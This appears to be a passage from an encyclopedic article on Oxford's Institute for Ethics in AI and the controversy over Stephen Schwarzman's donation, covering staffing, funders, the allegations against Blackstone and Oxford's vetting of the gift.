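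Neither Schwarzman nor anyone from Blackstone has a seat on the Council, and Schwarzman does not appear among the Institute's managers. When the building opened, the University of Oxford called him Patron of the Schwarzman Centre, a title attached to the building rather than the Institute. Oxford has not made public any formal role for him in running the Institute. The papers from the negotiations are confidential, so he may have a private right to be consulted, but there is no evidence of one. A donor without a seat can still have influence if an institute hopes for more of his money, and Schwarzman's foundation later paid for another of the Institute's programmes.

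### Growth and turnover

At the launch, Oxford promised to recruit more academics in the coming months, particularly in AI and society and in political philosophy. It advertised both posts in April 2021. The first, announced in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Apply now for new Associate Professor role in AI and Society* (2021), was a permanent job shared with that department, and Ekaterina Hertog now holds it. The second was to connect research on AI and democracy with policymaking at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Nobody on the Institute's 2026 staff list has a matching title. (Oxford also promised a new website, which it has dated both to the day of the launch and to October 2021.)

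The Institute for Ethics in AI has grown since its launch. In 2026 its staff list, *Institute team*, included three senior managers, six other professors and lecturers, six postdoctoral fellows and eight doctoral scholars. They are no longer all philosophers. Ignacio Cofone, for instance, is a professor of law, and three of the doctoral scholars are computer scientists.

Of the five academics named in 2020, only Véliz is still on the list. Conitzer is not on it either. Permanent posts did not keep everyone, but they made replacement easier. When a tutor leaves, the college still has undergraduates to teach, so it has its own reason to want a successor. The Jesus College post was open again in late 2024, and the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Academic Vacancies* gave a December deadline. Raphaël Millière is now an associate professor affiliated with the college.

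### The move and the change of director

The Institute moved into the Schwarzman Centre in autumn 2025, soon after its first director, Tasioulas, left. He resigned in September 2025, according to *Questions about Sexual Harassment at Oxford* (2025), a blog post about a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg reported that the University had begun investigating allegations of harassment against him five months earlier, but did not publish the details of the allegations or the University's findings. Tasioulas denies the allegations, according to *Sexual harassment at Oxford (a continuing saga, alas)* (2025), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. The blog also reported that he had stepped down to return to Australia.

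Edward Harcourt, an Oxford philosopher, took over as Director for what was meant to be 12 months, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's undated notice *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director*. From 2018 to 2022 he had worked at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funding body, where he helped develop a programme on responsible AI.

Harcourt probably started as interim director between September and early December 2025, since OxTalks, the University's events calendar, lists him as host of an Institute seminar on 3 December. He was still interim director in March 2026. By that summer, the University of Oxford profile *Professor Edward Harcourt* listed him as Director, as the staff list does. Oxford therefore seems to have dropped "interim" from his title before his 12 months were over, although no announcement of a longer appointment has turned up.

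### The fellowship programme and other funders

The Institute's main new venture since the launch is the Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which brings in well-known people over five years to work on particular problems. In May 2024, Oxford advertised for someone to lead it in a job listing titled *Director of Research*, which included Schwarzman's name in the programme's title. When the programme began in March 2025, its title no longer included his name, but his foundation was still paying for it. Caroline Green, the Institute's Director of Research, leads the programme.

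The University of Oxford's *Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI launches Accelerator Fellowship Programme* (2025) names the first four fellows, including Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The Accelerator Fellowship Programme's *Meet Our Fellows* page lists later fellows, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, and several artists. These appointments differ from the college posts. The fellows bring experience and contacts from outside Oxford, but the programme has funding for only five years.

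In November 2026 the programme held a conference at the Palace of Westminster with a Harvard centre that studies labour. According to Democratic Intelligence's *AI*, the conference was about how the leading AI companies are governed and how much say their workers have. A private equity investor might not have chosen this subject, so it is some evidence that the programme sets its own agenda, but the evidence is weak because the conference was about AI companies rather than firms like Blackstone.

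The Institute also has other funders. According to RUSI's *John Tasioulas* profile, Tasioulas and Landemore, who were both on the launch panel, worked on a humanistic ethics of AI with funding from Schmidt Futures. Schmidt Futures is the philanthropic venture of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. One doctoral scholar has a scholarship named after the investment firm Baillie Gifford, and Philipp Koralus, who directs the Institute's Human-Centered AI Lab, holds the McCord professorship, whose name suggests another benefactor. These funders make the Institute less dependent on Schwarzman, but outsiders cannot tell by how much without knowing the amounts.

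## Objections to the gift and the University's replies

In September 2019, three months after Oxford announced the gift, 42 people and groups published an open letter against it. Cherwell described them as academics and other staff, students, local people, councillors and activist groups. The signatories wrote that Oxford would build the Schwarzman Centre with "the proceeds of the exploitation and disenfranchisement of vulnerable people". Some weeks later the letter had 94 signatures, and Yale Daily News counted 23 faculty members, 29 students and 19 alumni among them. By November it had more than 100.

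### The critics' case

The signatories accused Blackstone of worsening the housing crisis and helping to destroy the Amazon rainforest, and argued that Schwarzman used his links with MIT, Yale and now Oxford to make such practices look legitimate. They wanted Oxford to release the details of its vetting and explain how it had decided to accept the gift. Common Ground, one of the groups that signed, wanted the University to reject the money outright. Jacob's *Isis* article is the fullest account of the critics' case, but he belonged to Common Ground and so took part in the dispute.

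A campaign called Oxford Against Schwarzman took up the letter's demands and added to them. According to Cherwell's *'Oxford Against Schwarzman' anticipates billionaire's arrival with new call to action*, the campaign wanted a guarantee against job losses and an elected body of academics, students, staff, alumni and local people to review the University's fundraising. On 25 February 2020 it protested at the Weston Library, where Oxford was presenting the architects' plans while staff were on strike.

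That month the Oxford branch of the University and College Union (UCU), which represents academics and other staff, also called for an elected body. The branch said the gift contradicted Oxford's aims on equality and climate change, and asked the University to clarify who would govern the Institute, Cherwell reported.

Some of the charges had little support. The union pointed out that Schwarzman had advised President Trump during the "Muslim travel ban", but that shows only that the two coincided. Blackstone denied that Schwarzman had any role in immigration policy, and Cherwell corrected its article to say that he had not spoken out in favour of the ban.

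### The University's case

Oxford's spokespeople repeatedly replied that a committee had approved Schwarzman after checking ethical, legal, financial and reputational issues, and that the University does not let donors influence academic work. They added that Oxford had no money for its long-planned humanities building until his gift.

Richardson argued that Oxford needed the money. In a radio interview quoted in Computer Weekly's *Oxford University accepts £150m for artificial intelligence research*, she said that Oxford would have to "engage more with philanthropy" to compete globally. The leading American universities are far richer, and two of them, Yale and MIT, had already received large gifts from Schwarzman. Brexit made the problem worse. Jacob, though a critic, wrote that many of Oxford's humanities faculties stood to lose over a quarter of their funding along with their EU research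 grants.

Richardson also said that a university should "delight in difference", including political difference. Peter Salovey, then Yale's president, had similarly warned in 2017 against "political litmus tests" for donors. This argument is a good answer to people who objected to Schwarzman's support for Trump, but it does not address the objections about evictions or deforestation.

The Independent reported that when the BBC pressed Richardson, she asked whether Oxford should really turn down a gift that would help hundreds of academics and thousands of students. Common Ground replied that if the Vice-Chancellor found refusal unthinkable, the size of the gift had got in the way of the ethics. The group had a point, since vetting is useful only if the University is prepared to refuse a very large gift.

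Blackstone defended itself by saying that it invests for pension funds with more than 31 million members in the United States alone. If its profits are tainted, so are many ordinary pensions, although Schwarzman, unlike the pensioners, runs the firm.

### Blackstone as a landlord

The housing allegation rests mainly on a letter sent to Schwarzman on 22 March 2019, before Oxford announced the gift (United Nations, 2019). Leilani Farha, the UN special rapporteur on housing, signed it with Surya Deva, the chair of a UN working group on business and human rights. They were independent experts who reported to the UN's Human Rights Council, so their letter was not a UN ruling.

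After the 2008 financial crisis, Blackstone bought large numbers of repossessed American homes and rented them out through a company called Invitation Homes. The experts put its holdings at 82,260 homes. They accused it of raising rents faster than other landlords, charging tenants $95 each time they paid late, and being quick to threaten eviction. They wrote that it had started eviction proceedings against 10% of its tenants in Charlotte, North Carolina, in 2013. They described a similar pattern in Europe, where Blackstone's companies bought cheap blocks of flats, renovated them and raised the rent, by up to 50% in the Swedish city of Uppsala.

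Blackstone replied three days later that the letter was full of errors. It said that Invitation Homes owned only 0.5% of the single-family homes for rent in the United States, so it had to charge the market price to find tenants. It also said that most tenants who received late-payment notices stayed in their homes, and that Swedish law would not allow a landlord to force out existing tenants with a 50% increase. Blackstone added that it was helping with a housing shortage and that Invitation Homes had spent $22,000 per home on improvements.

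Blackstone was right about some of the numbers. The experts had compared rents across Los Angeles in one quarter with Invitation Homes' rents across the western states in a different quarter. They also wrote that landlords evict more than 7,400 families and individuals every day in neighbourhoods where private equity firms have invested heavily. That would be 2.7 million a year, which is hard to believe for those neighbourhoods alone.

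But a landlord's national share is a poor measure of its local power. Invitation Homes had concentrated its houses in 17 markets, and in some districts of Los Angeles the largest rental companies together owned more than 15% of all homes.

The two sides used different standards, so better numbers would not have settled the dispute. Blackstone said that it obeyed local law and charged market rents. The United Nations experts measured affordability against household income, and a market rent can be unaffordable by that measure.

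### The Amazon port

The best-known environmental allegation came two months after the announcement, in The Intercept's *A Top Financier of Trump and McConnell Is a Driving Force Behind Amazon Deforestation* (2019). It concerned Hidrovias do Brasil, a shipping company with a river port for soybeans at Miritituba, in the Amazon. Blackstone owned 9.3% of Hidrovias directly, and Pátria, an investment firm that The Intercept called a Blackstone company, owned another 55.8%. Lorries bring the soybeans to the port along the BR-163 highway, and deforestation had increased around the road. The Intercept reported that Hidrovias had helped develop the highway and that Brazil's government had chosen the company as a partner for further work.

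Blackstone (2019) called the claims "blatantly wrong and irresponsible". It said Hidrovias had no interest in the road and was not paving it, and that the government had operated the road since 1976. Hidrovias shipped only for traders who kept to the Amazon Soy Moratorium, an agreement not to buy soy grown on illegally deforested land. Blackstone added that the port reduced carbon emissions by moving the cargo of about 90,000 trucks a year onto the water.

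The two accounts of the road conflict, but the port matters even if Blackstone's is correct. The best evidence on the port comes from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies, which had approved the project. According to The Intercept, the IFC found that the port would probably make transport cheaper for farmers and so speed up the conversion of natural habitats into farmland. The IFC also judged the port's own effect to be "marginal", because other ports and road-building were opening up the region too. This evidence supports the weaker charge that Blackstone had a stake in a business that probably added to the pressure on the forest, but it does not show that Schwarzman was a "driving force". Blackstone's funds sold their last shares in Hidrovias in May 2021.

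### What Oxford's rules required

Christ Church's *Ethical Gift Giving Policy* (2020) reproduces Oxford's guidelines on accepting gifts as they stood within a year of the Schwarzman gift. They required the University to refuse the proceeds of crime. In less clear cases, it only had to consider certain questions, such as whether the money came from unethical activity, or whether the gift would link the University to someone who had received "serious adverse public comment". Schwarzman had plainly received such comment, but the guidelines left the committee free to accept his gift.

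They were stricter about donors with a "tarnished" reputation. Oxford would consider their gifts if the behaviour that had damaged their reputation had "clearly ceased". Blackstone was still a very large landlord in 2019. Oxford has not said whether the committee disbelieved the allegations or thought they had not tarnished Schwarzman enough to matter.

The guidelines also made it unlikely that Oxford would reopen its decision because of the Amazon story. Oxford reconsiders a gift only if new information might have made the gift unacceptable and the University "could not reasonably have known" that information at the time. The Intercept's Brazilian edition had investigated the port and the highway in 2016, so Oxford could have known. Oddly, the rule means the University does not have to look again at a problem that it should have found the first time.

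Once Oxford has approved a donor, it assumes later gifts are acceptable unless circumstances have changed. That would have made it easier to accept Schwarzman's additions in 2022 and 2023.

### Vetting behind closed doors

The committee that approved Schwarzman as a donor is now called the Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding. Its current rules are in the University of Oxford's *Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding* (2009, amended several times since). Council, Oxford's governing body, makes most of the appointments. It chooses the chair, up to two outsiders who know about business, and five members of Congregation, the large assembly of academics and senior staff. The committee can decide a case itself or send it to Council, and it reports to Council once a year. Council also had to approve the Schwarzman gift, which had been checked by a committee it had largely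 appointed.

Cherwell's *Lack of transparency* (2025) reported that the committee reviews gifts above £1 million and riskier ones of any size, and that it declined 12% of potential donations in 2021/22. That figure does not show how large the rejected gifts were.

Oxford at first said it had to keep the talks secret until both sides had signed. That reason stopped applying in June 2019. In a statement reprinted in Workers' Weekly's *No to the "Stephen A Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities"* (2020), the campaign alleged that non-disclosure agreements covered the ethical review as well as the negotiations. When critics asked for the committee's findings, the University refused, citing its "commercial interests".

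Jacob quoted from a letter in which Max Todd explained the refusal by arguing that Oxford competes for funds with similar institutions and that disclosure would put it at a disadvantage. Jacob called Todd "the Information Commissioner", but this must be a mistake, because the Information Commissioner is an outside regulator. The University of Oxford's *Complaints procedure* page says people can appeal to the Commissioner when the University refuses their requests. Todd was evidently writing for Oxford, though his post is unconfirmed.

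In February 2020 Oxford also refused a Student Union request for documents from its vetting of Schwarzman, as Cherwell reported in *University refuses to release Schwarzman vetting documents*. A spokesperson told Cherwell that releasing such papers could harm Oxford's relationship with the person it had vetted and put off other donors. That is a reasonable worry about a confidential file, but the University had also told the Student Union that the committee reviews "publicly available information" about a donor. If that was all the committee used, Oxford was mainly protecting its opinion of facts that anyone could look up, and the University could have published a short statement of its reasons without releasing the file.

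Oxford had lost a similar argument ten years earlier. In *University of Oxford* (2009), the Information Commissioner's Office ruled on a request for papers about an entrepreneur's gift, which an earlier donations committee had considered. Oxford claimed that the papers were commercially sensitive and partly personal, but the Commissioner rejected both claims and ordered Oxford to release the papers within 35 days. That ruling doesn't guarantee the same result for the papers on Schwarzman's gift, and the Commissioner later upheld Oxford's refusal to name an anonymous donor of £10 million. Still, the critics had a decent case to take to the Commissioner, and there is no sign that anyone did.

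Oxford at least disclosed the donor and the amount, so the Schwarzman gift does fairly well by a standard that academics described to Cherwell during the dispute over the anonymous £10 million. They said universities should declare large donations so that outsiders can judge the independence of the work the money funds.

### Influence and ethics washing

Oxford told the Student Union that its policy does not let donations influence academic policy or appointments. According to Cherwell, this meant that Schwarzman would not receive "any honorary fellowship or associated role". Yet he is now Patron of the Schwarzman Centre, which seems to be an associated role.

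An academic freedom policy like this limits what a donor can do to research that the University has already chosen, but it does little about a donor who helps to choose the subject. The Institute seems to have been Schwarzman's idea. In *Back to the Future*, an essay in the London Magazine, Fooks (2026) saw the Institute as a sign that the humanities can attract money only by being useful to the world's elites. That generalization is too broad, since the same gift houses medieval languages and music. But Schwarzman did move AI ethics up Oxford's list of priorities, which the policy could not have prevented.

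To accuse a funder of "ethics washing" is to say that it supports ethics research to improve its reputation or hold off regulation. Critics did accuse Schwarzman of using the gift as a whole to improve his reputation. René Christian Moya, who directs the campaign group Housing Is A Human Right, told Jacob that Schwarzman was trying to "rehab" his reputation by buying some of Oxford's prestige. That criticism would apply equally if he had paid only for a concert hall. No known critic has used the term "ethics washing" about the Institute in particular. The charge of holding off regulation fits Schwarzman badly, because he had called for early rules on AI, although he wanted companies to have a part in them.

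Schwarzman has a larger financial interest in those rules now than he did in 2019. Blackstone bought the American data-centre company QTS in 2021 for about $10 billion, including its debts. In 2024 it led the purchase of AirTrunk, which runs data centres across Asia and Australia, in a deal that valued the company at more than A$24 billion. AI companies need data centres to train and run their models, so Blackstone profits when AI grows quickly, and limits on their electricity or land use could cost it money. Oxford accepted both of Schwarzman's later gifts after the QTS purchase.

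The Institute's known work does not look deferential to technology companies. Tasioulas openly criticised corporate language in AI ethics, and Véliz's *Privacy Is Power* calls for an end to the trade in personal data. But neither had much reason to mention Blackstone. Work on who owns the data centres, or on landlords that use software to set rents and chase late payments, would test the Institute's independence harder. Only a full search of its researchers' publications could show whether they have addressed Blackstone's data centres.

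### A building or people

Oxford Against Schwarzman said that the University needed "investment in people not buildings". Many of Oxford's teachers had insecure contracts, and the campaign complained in February 2020 that nobody had published the cost of running the new building or promised to protect jobs. In a later editorial for Alliance magazine, *Why philanthropists should steer clear of Oxford University*, Charles Keidan asked why anyone should give to Oxford after a court found that it had put two creative writing lecturers on sham contracts.

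Later accounts support the worry about running costs. In The Spectator's *Oxford's grand new building reveals the university's misplaced priorities* (2026), an academic praised the concert hall but complained that it was "seriously expensive to hire", with no discount for members of the University. The academic also noted that so much of the gift had gone into the building that money for its upkeep had to come from elsewhere. Fooks reported that the faculties in effect pay rent for their space, that seven of them have trouble sharing the teaching rooms, and that at least two administrators had resigned in the first year. Neither compared the costs with those of the 22 buildings the faculties used before, so it is unclear whether the humanities are worse off overall.

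A writer in The Spectator would have kept the concert hall and theatre and spent the rest of the gift on students. Invested at 4% a year, the full £185 million would permanently fund 1,480 bursaries of £5,000 a year. But Schwarzman had not offered Oxford £185 million to spend as it liked. The criticism applies better to Richardson's original request for a building.

The Centre has defenders. The novelist Philip Pullman, who lives in Oxford, welcomed the plan in 2019 as "one of the most exciting ideas for a long time". Alexandra Vincent, the Centre's chief executive, told The Spectator that the Centre was about "bringing people in" and she wanted to talk to students, academics and community groups about how they could use it. In his blog post *The Schwarzman Centre*, Saumarez Smith (2026) admired the "astonishing spaces for music" and how quickly people had filled the building, though everyone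 he spoke to worried about its effect on central Oxford. Even Fooks conceded that many students and staff had enjoyed the climate control during the summer's heatwaves.

She was less happy about the donor's name above the door and his portrait by the south entrance. Danny Dorling, an Oxford geography professor, had told Yale Daily News in 2019 that taking the money would teach students that the "greedy and nasty" could be rewarded too. Blackstone's spokesman called the remark slanderous. The University's spokesman appealed to tradition, pointing to the Sheldonian Theatre, which has carried the name of its main backer, Gilbert Sheldon, since the 1660s.

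A writer in The Oxford Blue, a student newspaper, used the same example against the University. Sheldon was associated with laws that persecuted Protestants outside the Church of England, but people who walk past his theatre now think only of his generosity. The writer suggested that donors who mean well should give without attaching their names. Schwarzman might not have agreed to that. According to Jacob, he once decided against giving Yale $125 million because it would not name a building after a living donor. Oxford could still change the name later, as it did when it removed the Sackler name from one of its libraries.
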